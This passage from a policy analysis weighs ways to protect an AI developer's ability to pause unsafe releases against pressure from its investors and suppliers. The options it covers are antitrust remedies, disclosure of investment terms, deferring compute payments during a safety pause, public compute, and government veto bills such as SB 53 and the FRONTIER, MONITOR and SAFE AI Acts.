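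Anthropic objected, telling the court in February 2025 that losing Google's investment would give an advantage to OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. A forced sale could also have lowered the value of Anthropic's shares and made it harder to raise money. The next month the department dropped the proposal, citing a risk of unintended consequences, and asked instead for advance notice of Google's future AI investments. When Mehta ruled on remedies that September, he banned Google from making exclusive distribution deals for its search engine and its Gemini app.

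Anthropic objected to a forced sale of Google's stake, although a developer that values its independence might have welcomed one. The objection shows how much Anthropic depended on Google at the time, but Anthropic may also have been right that a forced sale would weaken it. A sale would have ended Google's interest as a shareholder without giving Anthropic another source of chips.

Competition law is also poorly suited to protecting a safety mission. If Google pressed Anthropic to release a model sooner, customers would get a new product and Google's own models would face more competition. A competition authority would have more reason to object if Google made Anthropic slow down. The law is most useful against exclusive compute deals, because a developer that can buy compute from several companies has less to fear from any one of them.

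### Publishing the contracts

*Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) argues that investors should test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. They cannot do this for Google's investment in Anthropic because, as Rijo found, the company blacked out the targets, treating them as unimportant to investors.

The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American share sales, could treat any term that ties a supplier's money to revenue or product releases as important enough to require publication. It could apply the same standard to the cloud contracts. Outsiders could then calculate how close a delay would bring Anthropic to losing money, and directors could no longer use an unpublished clause as an excuse. Publication would reveal a supplier's influence but not reduce it, because the company would still owe the same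 amount.

The main objection is that publishing prices could damage competition. If Amazon knew exactly what Google charged Anthropic, it would have less reason to offer a lower price. A rule that required companies to publish only revenue targets, delivery priority and the supplier's rights to withhold money or chips would mostly avoid this. Anthropic would still lose some bargaining power if other investors could copy the terms it had given Google.

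### Suspending payments during a safety pause

A contract could let a developer postpone its minimum payments while it held back a dangerous model, which would directly reduce the pressure from compute bills. The table shows the estimated cost to Anthropic's suppliers of a six-month suspension, assuming every payment arrived six months late and the suppliers charged no extra interest. The estimate uses a rate of 9% a year, the normal rate on Broadcom's loan to Anthropic.

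| Payments covered | Amount postponed | Cost to suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Average minimums to Google, Amazon and Microsoft | $17 billion | $0.8 billion |
| All commitments, year to September 2027 | $35 billion | $1.6 billion |
| All commitments, average rate from October 2027 to 2030 | $59 billion | $2.6 billion |

If suppliers expected one such pause every ten years, they could cover the cost in the second row by charging about $160 million more a year, or roughly 0.2% of the bill, so the clause looks cheap on these figures. The clause would matter most from late 2027, when Anthropic's payments rise sharply. Even with it, Anthropic could lose customers during the pause, and Google could defer an investment tied to revenue unless the contract also suspended the revenue test.

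The main objection is that a developer with weak sales could call its difficulties a safety pause. Suppliers would want an independent body to confirm the danger, and they might not accept a committee appointed by the developer. Smaller suppliers might also be unable to afford the clause, whatever its average cost. Many have borrowed to build their data centres and must pay their lenders every month, even if Anthropic has a good reason to pause.

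### Publicly funded compute

Governments could offer developers compute that their corporate shareholders don't own. A developer in a dispute with Amazon would then have another supplier. Existing public systems are far too small for this. Isambard-AI, one of Britain's most powerful public supercomputers, cost about £225 million, less than Anthropic spent on compute every three days in the third quarter of 2026.

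A public system of that size would be more useful for outside safety testing. Researchers could examine a model without asking its developer or a cloud company for chips, and their results could support a director who wanted to delay the model.

The main objection is that the government would become the supplier. Officials could withdraw compute from a developer that displeased them, a real concern given the Defense Department's treatment of Anthropic in 2026. Independent management and long contracts would reduce the danger, but a legislature could still cut the budget.

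### Government power to stop a release

A public authority that could block a dangerous model would spare directors from having to choose between the mission and a supplier's goodwill.

State law already provides some enforcement. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, about what Anthropic took in every eight minutes in the third quarter. The law makes it riskier for developers to break their published promises, but they largely decide what those promises are.

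Three proposals in Congress would go further, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department that could test advanced models and block dangerous ones. None had become law by 4 December 2026.

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would give the regulator this power without setting binding federal safety standards.
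- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how quickly models' abilities grow. It would also make developers liable when their models harm other people in ways nobody intended.

The SAFE AI Act would be most useful against influence that outsiders cannot see. An evaluator working inside a company could notice that managers had shortened a test, and could examine models used internally but never released, which a rule that applies only at release would not cover. The Act's liability provision would also give injured people a clearer right to sue, which Delaware's public benefit law does not provide.

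Anthropic may not resist all of this, since Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that it will accept embedded evaluators even if its competitors do not. But most of the SAFE AI Act's provisions would not take effect for 18 months, so even if it passed quickly, the companies would still make most of the decisions in 2027 themselves.

The main objection to a government veto is that officials may misuse it. They could block a safe model to punish a company, or approve a dangerous one because they wanted it for the military. In August 2026, a federal court found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech. Clear standards and quick court appeals would limit such abuse, so the FRONTIER Act's lack of binding standards is a serious weakness. Suppliers could also lobby the regulator, as they can lobby a developer's board, but the regulator does not depend on them for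 chips.
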